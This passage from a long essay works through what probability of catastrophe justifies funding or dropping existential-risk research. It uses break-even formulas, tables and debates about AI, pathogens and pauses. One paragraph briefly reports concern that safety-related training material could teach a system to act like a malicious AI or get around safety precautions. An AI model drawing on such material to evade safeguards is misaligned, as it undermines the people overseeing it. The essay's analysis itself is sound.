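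Treating 1 percent as the minimum probability for any proposed catastrophe also leads to absurd results. If 100 possible catastrophes were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. It isn't hard to think of 100 ways for the world to end, and I doubt many people believe this makes the end of the world more likely than not. Most of the risks on such a list must have a probability far below 1 percent, so an advocate needs a reason to think a particular risk is an exception.

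*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* makes the related objection that people often assume an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 or 5 percent chance because one orders of magnitude smaller has happened. The essay is about AI, but the objection also applies to Nanda's argument from Covid to a pandemic that kills everyone. Covid showed that governments can be badly unprepared, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a disease could reach everyone, including the crew of every submarine.

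Nanda replied that estimates can be wrong in both directions, and asked why error should favour doing nothing. He accepted that it is easy to come up with ideas that sound 1 percent likely and are wrong, and that some bias towards inaction is therefore sensible. He and his critic both ended up thinking it reasonable to act because you are fairly confident, after looking into it, that the chance is at least 1 percent. The critic objected to arguing "even if it's only 1 percent" with no other support.

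Another reader thought the critic was too worried about the number. On this view, the reasons serious researchers have given for thinking the risk is real are what matter, and a sceptic should answer them. That is fair, but if the figure doesn't matter, an advocate can't also use it to show that the risk has passed a threshold.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody knows". *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. Tom made this mistake in his fourth turn against Maya.

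A low estimate of extinction risk needs support too. One reader of Chappell's argument guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million, and knew of no quantitative empirical model that suggested otherwise. That implies 800 expected deaths, which nobody would call urgent. But if there is no good model of the risk, the 1 in 10 million estimate isn't based on one either.

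### The prior for superintelligence

A commenter called fergusq, who says they are an AI researcher, made a more specific objection to Chappell's first premise. They argued that history contains so many decades that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular one must be far below 1 percent. Evidence could raise that chance, but fergusq didn't think there was much. In their view, language models lacked abilities that general intelligence would need, such as working out what they can't do and learning it efficiently, so progress in language models didn't count as progress towards superintelligence.

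Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts think that more of the same could lead to it.

fergusq answered partly with a story about the 1840s. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine. The Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote about it enthusiastically, and Ada Lovelace, who translated his article, warned against exaggerated ideas of what it could do. Computing must have seemed to be moving very fast, but the first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came a century later, in 1945.

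This is a good reason not to expect superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show that the chance is below 1 percent. As Chappell replied, Lovelace and Menabrea could have been 99 percent sure that they would soon hit an obstacle and still have given rapid progress a 1 percent chance. We can't infer from one stalled field how often fields stall, and to put the chance well below 1 percent we would need to know that they nearly always do. Chappell also suggested imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He would find it incredible if the present weren't on it.

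Another commenter, David Mathers, made a rough estimate. He assumed a 25 percent chance of AGI in the next hundred years, which he admitted might be too high, and spread it evenly to get 2.5 percent per decade. He then divided by five to be cautious about the coming decade, which left 0.5 percent. Mathers thought that was still worth worrying about, given how dramatic the consequences would be. He was therefore defending Chappell with a figure below Chappell's own threshold, though he didn't seem to see this as a problem.

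Mathers also thought that fergusq should leave some room for being wrong, since other intelligent people who had studied the question disagreed. fergusq answered that we should judge arguments, not the people who make them, and that the burden of proof was on whoever made the extraordinary claim. Mathers had already said that he didn't think the burden was necessarily on his side, so the exchange had become burden-of-proof tennis.

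It's hard to see what could have settled the disagreement. Yarrow Bouchard, who joined in later, pointed out that someone who gives AGI a 2 percent chance within ten years can't be proved wrong if it doesn't arrive. That person gives a decade without AGI a probability of 98 percent, while someone who puts the chance of AGI at 0.002 percent gives it 99.998 percent. Their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of 1,000, but ten years without it would barely favour either one. They would learn more by watching for earlier signs, such as whether AI systems acquire the abilities that fergusq thought were missing. AI has advanced a great deal since fergusq wrote in January 2026, which makes it harder to be nearly certain that this line of research won't lead to AGI.

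### Whether anyone can reduce the risk

fergusq had another objection, which would stand even if the chance were 1 percent: nobody can do safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Several of Nanda's readers had made a similar point in 2022. If a problem is important, that doesn't mean there is a good plan for making it smaller. Nanda guessed that his movement could reduce the risk from AI by about a tenth. If it starts at 1 percent, that would take it to 0.9 percent and save 8 million lives in expectation. But the guess about the tenth matters as much as the guess about the 1 percent, and it has had much less attention.

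Some of the readers tried to work out what such a reduction would cost. Their estimates of what the money would achieve were guesses too. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, they imply:

- $100 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points: $12,500 per life
- $10 billion to cut it by 0.1 points: $1,250 per life
- $10 billion to cut it by 1 point: $125 per life

Well-studied health programmes save a life for around $5,000, which is less than the first estimate but more than the other two. The reader who suggested $100 billion got the cost down to about $1,780 per life by counting seven generations of people. The reader behind the cheapest estimate also expected later money to achieve far less than the first $10 billion. If the total risk is only 1 percent, cutting it by 1 percentage point would mean eliminating it.

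Any one person's chance of making a difference is much smaller than 1 percent, and some readers wondered whether this made the argument similar to Pascal's mugging, in which a huge promised payoff seems to compel action despite a tiny probability. Nanda thought AI safety was no worse in this respect than an ordinary political campaign, where each supporter is also unlikely to change the result.

Shah is more hopeful than fergusq about research on future systems. He told 80,000 Hours that people can already study many of the underlying problems, such as how to supervise a system that is better than you at the task, and can improve their methods before the danger arrives. But he said that success with the systems of the time wasn't much evidence about superhuman ones, because current systems didn't yet have the features that worried him. His case for tractability therefore depends mostly on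 being able to anticipate problems.

### Whether the work could backfire

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could also make things worse if AI systems are bound to fail eventually. Safety measures would then only postpone the failure, and the systems would become more powerful in the meantime, so the failure would do more damage. Someone who thinks the measures might prevent the failure altogether can reject the argument's first premise.

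Shah's more concrete example was training AI systems on extra material about AI safety. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers liked this idea because the systems could then help with safety research. Opinion has since turned against it, because the material might teach a system to act like a malicious AI or show it how to get around safety precautions. A company that had promised to include the material would have been committed to doing something that now looks harmful.

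One of Nanda's readers worried that people who accepted only part of the argument about AI risk had started DeepMind and OpenAI, and that such people may be willing to trade a little safety for power. The reader offered this suspicion only as a fairly compelling story.

None of this shows that safety work does harm on balance, but a moderate chance of harm can use up most of the benefit. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of cutting a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent, and a 40 percent chance of raising it to 1.1 percent. The expected reduction is:

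0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02 percentage points

That is a fifth of what the project would achieve if it were certain to help, or 1.6 million lives in expectation instead of 8 million. If the two chances were equal, the benefit would be zero, whether the initial risk was 1 percent or 20 percent.

### Whether AI risk is still neglected

In 2022 Nanda said that fewer than 500 people in the world were working on the risk from AI. By 2026 fergusq was arguing that the problem was no longer neglected, because the big AI companies, many other organisations and some governments took it seriously, and there was a lot of money for safety research. Chappell said he didn't know enough about that research to comment on this point.

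The case for adding money to a problem does weaken as spending on it grows. By the formula 80,000 Hours uses, if spending grows tenfold and nothing else changes, an extra dollar does about a tenth as much good. But a tenth of a very large benefit may still be worth having. The reduction also depends on which spending you count. fergusq mentioned that almost every university does research on AI, but most of that research isn't about AI's dangers.

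Some kinds of work may have hardly any money or people even if the field as a whole has plenty. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah praised AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that rates AI companies on how well they guard against severe risks. One man ran it in perhaps half his working time. Shah said that if he had to change career, his top two choices would be work of this sort and finding ways to speed up AI governance, which he expected to fall behind the technology. Someone with $10 million to spend would want to know about gaps like these, and couldn't identify them just by learning that the overall risk was 1 percent.

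### What a 1 percent risk justifies

The probability you need also depends on what you propose to do. Another of Nanda's readers applied the argument to a ten-year pause in AI development. If AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the pause would halve that chance, the pause would save about 80 million people in expectation. But around 68 million people would die each year during the pause, and medical advances from AI might have saved them. Over ten years that is 680 million deaths, more than eight times the number the pause would save.

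This comparison assumes that without a pause AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, starting at once. If it would have prevented only a tenth of them, the pause is slightly better. The comparison also leaves out future generations, and Nanda thought most people would care about the end of humanity for reasons beyond the deaths of those now alive. Still, he agreed that his argument wasn't enough to support a long pause for a small reduction in risk, though he thought it did support much more technical safety research, which would require far smaller sacrifices.

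Nanda also accepted that someone could believe both of his figures and still reasonably think that global poverty, climate change or factory farming was the bigger problem, though he disagreed. Several readers took this as a serious concession, because if longtermism is needed to show that existential risks come first, and not just that they are very important, the introductory courses can't leave it out. Nanda replied that he rarely met anyone who accepted his figures and still put another cause first. That may be true, but the priorities of the people he meets don't show that his figures are enough to put existential risks first.

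A 1 percent chance of extinction is enough to justify acting if some action would reduce that chance by a worthwhile amount, probably wouldn't increase it, and would be worth the resources it took. With those conditions added, the argument is strong and doesn't need longtermism. A 1 percent chance by itself is a good reason to look for such an action, which is most of what Chappell was asking for.

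None of these advocates proposes dropping every risk below 1 percent. Nanda thought a 0.1 percent chance was enough to act on for biology, Mathers thought 0.5 percent was enough for AI, and Chappell wanted to spend something on any risk above about one in a million. If a funder learned that the chance of an extinction-level pathogen was 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, the same research would be worth half as much, which might still be more than it cost.

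## How a threshold for dropping a research area is worked out

If halving a risk halves what a research grant is worth, then at some probability the grant stops being worth its cost. A funder can calculate that probability, but needs three other numbers first:

- L, the loss if the catastrophe happens, counted here in deaths
- f, the fraction of the risk that the money would remove
- B, the good the same money would do elsewhere, counted here in lives saved

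If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the money saves p × f × L lives in expectation. It beats the alternative when:

p × f × L > B

Dividing both sides by f × L gives the probability at which the two options are equally good:

break-even probability = B ÷ (f × L)

Below that point the money would do more good elsewhere, which is a reason to drop the area. A familiar principle of risk management is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before you can safely ignore it. The formula is consistent with this, since doubling L halves the threshold. But the threshold depends just as much on f and B, which aren't part of the principle.

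Suppose a foundation has $1 billion. Health programmes that save a life for $5,000 would save 200,000 people with it, so B is 200,000. If only people alive today count, L is 8 billion. The threshold then depends on f, for which these values are invented:

| Fraction of the risk that $1 billion removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
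| 0.25 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.25 percent |

On these assumptions, 1 percent is the right threshold only if $1 billion removes exactly 0.25 percent of the risk. If it removes four times as much, a funder who stops at 1 percent stops too early. If it removes only 0.1 percent of the risk, the funder should have stopped when the risk fell below 2.5 percent.

The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the donation, as long as f and B shrink in proportion. For example, a donor with $1,000 would save a fifth of a life elsewhere and remove a millionth as much of the risk as the foundation would.

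When f is small enough, the threshold goes above 100 percent, and the money is better spent elsewhere even if the catastrophe is certain without it. Thornley (2026) illustrates this in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). At the end of time, God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but you would still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the coin. Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety have a much better chance of making a difference than the stranger does. But pointing to a high risk is not enough to justify their work, because the case for it also depends on f.

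For a single yes-or-no decision about the same money, the action threshold and the drop threshold are the same number. They differ when closing a programme would also lose something valuable, such as a team that took years to build. The net saving is then smaller than the salaries saved, so the drop threshold is lower than the probability that would have justified starting the programme. A small study can also be worth funding below the threshold because of what it might reveal.

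### How much of the risk the money removes

Of the three numbers, f is usually the hardest to estimate. One donor, who edits AI safety research for a living, published an estimate that put the chance of AI destroying the world or removing all humans from it at 6 percent. The donor guessed that some available measure would cut this risk by a tenth, and that there was a 10 percent chance of identifying the measure and a 10 percent chance of carrying it out. Multiplying the three guesses gives an f of 0.1 percent, which at a 6 percent risk means 480,000 lives saved in expectation. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the work would be worth doing if it cost less than $1.92 billion.

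The donor then decided that both of the 10 percent guesses were too optimistic, and gave to the Against Malaria Foundation. Nobody had measured either number, and if each should have been 5 percent, f falls to 0.025 percent and the break-even probability at a cost of $1.92 billion rises from 6 percent to 24 percent. A reader objected that you can reach almost any answer by splitting a claim into steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability. The reader thought nobody had a detailed enough model of the risk to be very sure that, for example, 1,000 researchers working for ten years couldn't solve the problem.

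Another common mistake is to use the average effect of the work instead of the effect of the next dollar. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* found this in the essay's estimate, which divided the whole research community's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. Since early researchers tend to take the best opportunities, the next person to join contributes less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk.

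Say that figure is 10 percent. The next $1 billion then does the following, with B and L as before:

| Already spent on the problem | Fraction removed by the next $1 billion | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percent | 0.025 percent |
| $10 billion | 1.4 percent | 0.17 percent |
| $100 billion | 0.15 percent | 1.7 percent |

Even if the risk stayed at 1 percent, a funder would be right to support the work at first and to stop later because other people had paid for the most useful parts. A fixed cut-off on the probability would not account for this change.

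### Future generations and rival causes

Counting future generations makes L larger and so lowers the threshold, by an amount that depends on how long humanity would last if it survived the danger. Suppose each later century adds 10 billion lives if humanity gets through it, and $1 billion removes 0.1 percent of the risk. If the chance of extinction in each later century is r, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r.

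| Who counts | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| people alive today | 8 billion | 2.5 percent |
| future people too, with a 20 percent risk in every later century | 48 billion | 0.42 percent |
| future people too, with a 1 percent risk in every later century | 998 billion | 0.02 percent |
| Bostrom's estimate for Earth | 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.000002 percent |

The second row is much closer to the first than to the last. Thorstad (2022) makes this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* as part of an argument that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the danger stays at 20 percent a century, preventing a catastrophe now gains humanity only about four more centuries on average. To expect an enormous future despite high risk today, you need something like the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that extinction risk is high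 now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

People disagree about the size of the future even more than about the risks. According to *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, estimates of how many people would be lost in an existential catastrophe span tens of orders of magnitude. The essay suggests that the low estimates may come from people who rely on one best-guess model and give almost no credence to models with higher stakes. That may be right, but a funder who takes the high estimates at face value will hardly ever drop a research area, because a threshold such as 0.000002 percent is only one in 50 million.

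That holds only if the alternative is something like a health programme. The size of the future makes no difference to a choice between two existential risks, as with the asteroids and pathogens in the first section. If the alternative removes a fraction f₂ of a risk with probability p₂, then B is p₂ × f₂ × L, and L cancels out:

break-even probability = p₂ × f₂ ÷ f

Suppose the alternative is a pathogen programme, where the risk is 3 percent and $1 billion removes 0.5 percent of that risk. In the area under review, $1 billion removes 0.1 percent of the risk, one-fifth of the share removed by the pathogen programme. The threshold is therefore 3 percent × 5, or 15 percent, whether the future holds 8 billion people or 10<sup>16</sup>. A funder with this alternative should drop the area even if its risk of extinction is 10 percent, which most people would find alarming. The area would still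 deserve attention from somebody with fewer options, or with money that can't go to pathogens.

### Different actions, different thresholds

In an old exchange on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers who worry about AI, a sceptic said they would "possibly" reconsider their attitude to research on AI risk. They would first need a convincing argument that the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent without the research, and that the research could cut it to 1 percent.

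Another participant asked why the answer was only "possibly". By normal standards, averting a 9 percent risk of extinction for far less than 9 percent of the world's annual output would be extremely good value. Counting only people alive today, it would save 720 million lives in expectation, which is worth $3.6 trillion at $5,000 per life.

The same participant compared a 9-point reduction in risk with the search for dangerous asteroids, which cost about $100 million and, on a generous estimate, removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. At that rate, removing a 9 percent risk would be worth at least $9 trillion. Governments also spend billions of dollars a year on biodefence and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. So anyone waiting for a 9-point reduction would probably never get to act, because people with lower standards would have paid for the work long before. They would be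 like a donor who refuses to fight malaria until each dollar prevents 1,000 cases. The participant thought the research would cut the risk by far less than 9 points.

The sceptic replied that they would also have to check the odds again, compare other ways of reducing existential risk, and decide whether donating or volunteering would help. These checks are sensible, but some of the answers were already part of the imagined argument, which included high confidence that the research removed nine tenths of the risk. Someone who accepts that and is still unsure about acting would need a very good alternative in mind.

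The asteroid comparison is less favourable than it looks. A one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, so the search cost $12,500 per life, and the health programmes would have saved more people with the same money. Governments could still reasonably fund the search, since the money probably wouldn't have gone to health programmes in poor countries. B is what the money would otherwise have done, so two funders with identical beliefs about asteroids can have different thresholds.

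A pause in AI development has a different threshold from a research grant because its main downside is delay. *AI pause can be the best course of action* (Gloor 2024) responds to critics who thought so extreme a measure needed very high confidence that AI would otherwise lead to ruin. Lukas Gloor put that risk at 70 percent, but thought the case for a pause didn't depend on so high an estimate. If the risk were only 5 percent, and there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would lower it to 4 percent, he thought the pause would clearly be worth it, even though people would die preventable deaths in the meantime.

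As with the ten-year pause considered earlier, that depends on how many deaths AI would have prevented in the meantime. Gloor's pause removes a fifth of the risk, and about 340 million people die in five years. Counting only people alive today, the break-even risk would be:

- 2.1 percent if AI would otherwise have prevented a tenth of those deaths
- 5.3 percent if it would have prevented a quarter
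- 21 percent if it would have prevented all of them

Gloor's 5 percent therefore passes unless AI would save nearly a quarter of everyone who dies in those years. Counting future generations would lower all three figures. It is hard to reach the critics' figure of more than 50 percent this way, because even if AI would have prevented every death, the pause would have to remove less than 8.5 percent of the risk. A critic might well believe the pause would remove that little, but then the disagreement is about whether pausing works. Gloor wanted people to argue about this, and thought they spent too much time on whether the baseline risk was high.

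One reader objected to the timing of the pause movement and wouldn't have supported it before GPT-5's release, even with a 5 percent risk of doom. If campaigners tried and failed to stop GPT-5, then GPT-6 and GPT-7, and nothing terrible happened, the idea of a pause could be widely ridiculed by the time a dangerous system arrived. Gloor agreed that timing was important. In the formula, a campaign that makes later pauses harder has a smaller f than it appears to have, and possibly a negative one, in which case no probability would justify the campaign.

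Another critic of calls to stop AI compared investigating future pandemics with banning the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A person can consistently support the investigation and oppose the ban without changing their estimate of the risk.

### Thresholds that people have announced

Funders seldom say what probability would make them change course. An exception is the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead announced that the fund would award prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund estimated that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15 percent chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future potential. It offered $500,000 for work that moved this estimate down to 7 percent or up to 35 percent, and $1.5 million for work that moved it below 3 percent or above 75 percent.

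The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimates of when AGI would arrive. It estimated a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043, with a lower threshold of 10 percent for a prize, and a 60 percent chance by 2100, with a lower threshold of 30 percent. Beckstead said the probabilities were his own, not necessarily his colleagues', and that they were betting odds he considered fair, without detailed published models behind them.

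He gave two main reasons for rewarding only large changes. They would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work and would be easier to recognise. A move from 15 to 14 percent would hardly affect any grant, and it would be hard to tell from noise in estimates this rough.

An estimate of 7 or 3 percent would significantly alter the fund's thinking, but Beckstead didn't promise to leave AI if the estimate reached either level. Both figures were also conditional on AGI arriving. If the chance of AGI by 2070 lay between his figures for 2043 and 2100, a 15 percent risk conditional on AGI meant an overall risk of 3 to 9 percent, and a 3 percent conditional risk meant 0.6 to 1.8 percent overall. The second range includes 1 percent, but nobody at the fund proposed 1 percent as a cut-off.

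FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest ended, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, who had also left, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023), now Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 for six winning essays.

Individual researchers have also announced thresholds, some of them based on dates. One person working on AI safety wrote that they would probably do something else if they thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 30 percent. A researcher speaking to students at Stanford in January 2020 gave a reason for thinking this way, saying that research done today is very unlikely to have a good effect on a single event more than 50 years away. He also said he would give AI safety a lower priority if he expected someone to run a copy of a human brain on a computer first, because the world would then be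 so different that present plans would be useless. In both cases the danger from AI might be just as great, but f would be much smaller.

Another commenter suspects that the risk of AI doom is under 0.1 percent, and thinks people should be nervous about taking expected values literally when a probability is below that figure. A person who says 0.09 percent probably can't tell whether the right number is several orders of magnitude lower. The commenter also thinks that people who sincerely put the risk at 1 percent should basically side with those who worry about AI.

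*My personal cruxes for focusing on existential risks* sets out the chain of beliefs that led a former schoolteacher into existential risk research. The author thought the first of these beliefs was only 1 percent likely, which a commenter found "pretty wild". The 1 percent was a credence in a premise and doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but the commenter's reaction shows that people differ a lot in how low a credence they will act on.

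### What the number has to specify

A threshold is useless unless the estimate compared with it refers to the same outcome. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, collects well-known people's estimates of p(doom) and warns that they don't all use the same definition. Some people mean an AI takeover, while others would include a large death toll from an AI-designed biological weapon. Often they don't give a time horizon either.

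An estimate needs at least an outcome, a date and an assumption about what people will do to prevent the outcome. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a survey in June that specified all three. Experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years, using five levels of harm, and gave estimates both with no action and with pragmatic mitigations. They thought 18 of the 24 risks were more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes if no action was taken. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

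That 10 percent is not comparable to a 1 percent threshold for extinction, because L is far smaller. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and the difference is clear once the outcome is stated.

A risk estimate can change by a factor of ten depending on the period it covers. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent in every decade, it is about 9.6 percent over a century. A funder who drops everything below 1 percent per century would keep funding work on this risk, but would drop it if the threshold were 2 percent per decade.

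Leaving out the assumption about future effort can lead to a self-defeating decision. Suppose a risk is 1.2 percent without further research and 0.8 percent with it. A committee that looks only at the second figure might cancel the research because the risk is below 1 percent, which would raise the risk to 1.2 percent. In the break-even formula, p should be the risk if this funder doesn't spend this money, given what everyone else is likely to do.

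Some readers of the Future Fund's announcement noticed this problem. One asked whether its probabilities assumed that governments wouldn't slow AI down. A high estimate would also lead the fund to spend more on safety, which should make the catastrophe less likely and so justify a lower estimate. One reader thought a figure above 35 percent would be much easier to argue for if the question took the current state of safety research and regulation as given.

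### Why people still use a round number

"Drop anything below 1 percent" is a rule of thumb. As the tables show, 1 percent is the right threshold only for one combination of f, B and L. But a rough rule has some advantages when there isn't time to calculate the threshold.

One advantage of a cut-off on the probability is that it saves time. A foundation may have dozens of possible catastrophes to consider, and finding a defensible f for even one of them could take months. The cut-off lets it discard most of the list quickly. Staff can also stop refining an estimate once it is clearly above or below 1 percent, since the difference between 4 and 6 percent wouldn't change the decision.

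A single threshold also makes causes easier to compare. If the asteroid, pathogen and AI teams each calculate their own, each will use its own estimate of how effective its work is, and the people who know most about f are often those whose jobs depend on it. With one threshold for everyone, the foundation only has to check one kind of estimate for bias.

The third advantage of a rule agreed in advance is that it lets a committee put an end to special pleading. Suppose Tom's committee funds Maya, and a review later puts the pathogen risk at 0.5 percent. Maya says her methods have improved, so f is larger than the committee thought and the threshold should be lower. If the next review finds that the methods haven't improved, she can say the committee forgot to count future generations. Because estimates of L vary so widely, she will never run out of replies, and each one might be sincere.

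The protection against special pleading comes from fixing the rule in advance, so a committee that did the calculation once and announced a threshold of 0.3 percent would have it too. A 1 percent threshold doesn't prevent special pleading altogether, because the result depends on how people divide up the risks. Ten independent risks of 0.9 percent each add up to an 8.6 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but a committee that considers them one at a time will drop all ten. An advocate with two risks of 0.6 percent can exceed the threshold by presenting them as a single research area.

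Applying a threshold year after year causes a similar problem. Some people would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 percentage point. Critics reply that anyone who followed this rule consistently would accept a 1 percent chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress. Over a century, that compounds to about 63 percent.

A 1 percent cut-off is also far stricter than ordinary practice. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against or take precautions against risks of around one in a million. This can be sensible because the precautions are cheap (B is small) and work well (f is large).

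Others object to numerical cut-offs of any size. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that governments have to prioritise, and notes that they don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion, but rejects using such estimates to choose. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, and recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in other ways. A funder who takes this advice still has to decide where the money goes, and so will use some threshold, even if it is unwritten.

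A foundation could keep the 1 percent threshold but use it only to decide which calculations to do first. It would fully estimate f and B for every risk above 1 percent, and for a risk below 1 percent only if somebody could explain why the money would be unusually effective. The asteroid proposal in the first section would qualify, because its break-even probability is 1 in 400,000, less than a third of the chance of an impact.

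## What a 1 percent rule does when the estimate is uncertain

A foundation that uses a 1 percent line only to decide which calculations to do first still needs a figure to compare with the line, and it may have several. Suppose Tom's committee asks two groups of modellers about one kind of engineered pathogen. The chance that it causes human extinction this century is 0.01 percent on the low-risk model and 5 percent on the high-risk model. The committee gives the low-risk model a credence of 90 percent and the high-risk model 10 percent.

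### The best guess and the average

The committee's best guess is 0.01 percent, because it thinks the low-risk model is probably right. Its average estimate weights each model by its credence:

0.9 × 0.01 percent + 0.1 × 5 percent ≈ 0.51 percent

The average is about 50 times the best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the model the committee thinks is probably wrong. It is still the right figure for a funder who wants to save the most lives in expectation. If a committee went by its best guesses and dropped 20 risks like this one, it would expect to be wrong about two of them, and each of those two would have a 5 percent chance of ending humanity.

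The average is still below 1 percent, so under the rule the committee drops the pathogen either way. It would keep the pathogen if its credence in the high-risk model were 20 percent instead of 10, but few people can tell whether they are 10 or 20 percent sure of a model.

The average risk is also not quite enough if the money would remove a larger fraction of the risk under one model than under the other. If the pathogen in the high-risk model spreads before anyone has symptoms, for example, a programme to detect outbreaks would remove a smaller fraction of the risk in the case that matters most. The committee would then have to average p × f, the risk times the fraction removed, instead of p.

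In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell applies the same reasoning to the size of the future. He argues that even if you are 99 percent sure of a model on which little is at stake, the other 1 percent can make the average stakes enormous. (This 1 percent is a credence in a model of the future, not the probability of a catastrophe.) In the last section's example, $1 billion removes 0.1 percent of a risk. If extinction would mean the loss of 48 billion lives, the break-even probability is 0.42 percent. If you instead give 1 percent credence to Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives and 99 percent to the 48 billion, the average loss is about 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and the break-even probability falls to 0.0002 percent. A funder who ignored every risk below 1 percent would then be using a threshold 5,000 times too high.

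Chappell was partly answering Thorstad, who had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Chappell thinks the stakes would be low only if the hypothesis were vanishingly unlikely. He has since used the term "best model fallacy" for calculating expected value from the most likely model alone. Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities.

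Chappell allows an exception when a high-stakes possibility on the other side cancels out the first. A commenter pointed out that many moderate losses can also add up to cancel it out. For example, a bell curve centred on zero includes some very large gains, but its average is still zero. Another commenter thought the argument worked only for people with precise probabilities. If you can say only that an action's expected value lies somewhere in a wide range, you may have no preference between acting and not acting, and a slight improvement to the action might not give you one.

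On the figures above, the high-stakes model contributes more than the other unless the credence in it is below about 1 in 200,000. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad points out that the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis combine several claims. The risk has to be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then stay low for a million years or more. He doesn't think this combination obviously deserves a credence of even 1 in 100,000. David Mathers, who found the question extremely hard, said he would probably side with Chappell against anyone who went below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, the high-stakes model still contributes about 20 times as much as the other.

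One of Chappell's readers argued that optimists are overconfident too, because someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis 10 percent seems to be committed to a minute risk of extinction in, say, the fiftieth century from now, if humanity gets that far. The reader withdrew the argument after working out that the risk could fall quite slowly, to 1 in N in the Nth century, and the expected length of humanity's future would still have no limit. That expected length grows very slowly, reaching only about 17 centuries over the next billion years. A simpler answer to the argument is that, at a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting 50 centuries, so anyone who saw it last that long would have excellent evidence that the danger had passed.

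### Grilo's reply about weights

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, had already given another reason for doubt. Preventing an extinction obviously makes a world with almost no future less likely, but it doesn't obviously make an astronomically good future more likely, because the resulting world may be only slightly better. In his extreme example, a project prevents extinction but everybody dies one second later, so ten billion people gain about 317 years of life in total.

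Chappell answered that such disappointing cases are possible but don't remove the good ones. Grilo accepted that if a model with 99 percent credence gives a value of about 1, and a model with 1 percent credence gives a value of a million, the unlikely model supplies 99.99 percent of the total. But he objected to the 1 percent credence. He thinks people often divide their credence among models without much evidence, and hardly ever give any model less than a tenth of an equal share. This can cause serious errors when the models differ enormously.

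His example is a survey of seven-year-olds about gravity. Suppose the children choose whether the force between two objects falls with the square, the 20th power or the 200th power of the distance. If 60 percent correctly choose the square and the rest split evenly, the average exponent is about 45. If only about 3 percent choose each wrong answer, the average is still about 9. The children don't know how to weight the options, and averaging doesn't help them.

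Grilo also thinks the credence should shrink as the stakes grow, and may shrink faster than they grow. Suppose one future is 1,000 times as large as another. If it is 100 times less likely, it contributes ten times as much to the expected value, but if it is 10,000 times less likely, it contributes a tenth as much. Chappell said he would deal with Pascal's mugging in roughly this way, but he found existential risk far more credible than a mugger's promise.

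Grilo is right that a model doesn't deserve 1 percent credence just because someone can conceive of it. His own view, that the credence shrinks faster than the stakes grow, needs support for the same reason. Physicists can correct the children because they have measured gravity, but nobody has measurements of the far future. The committee is in a better position with its pathogen because it can ask the high-risk modellers what they assumed about transmission and whether laboratory results support those assumptions. If the modellers can't answer, 10 percent is probably too high.

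### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The committee has so far allowed for only two models, and both could be wrong. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has a similar problem, because the figure is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to account for the chance that the reasoning is flawed.

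Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either the catastrophe happens and the argument is sound, or it happens and the argument is flawed, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)
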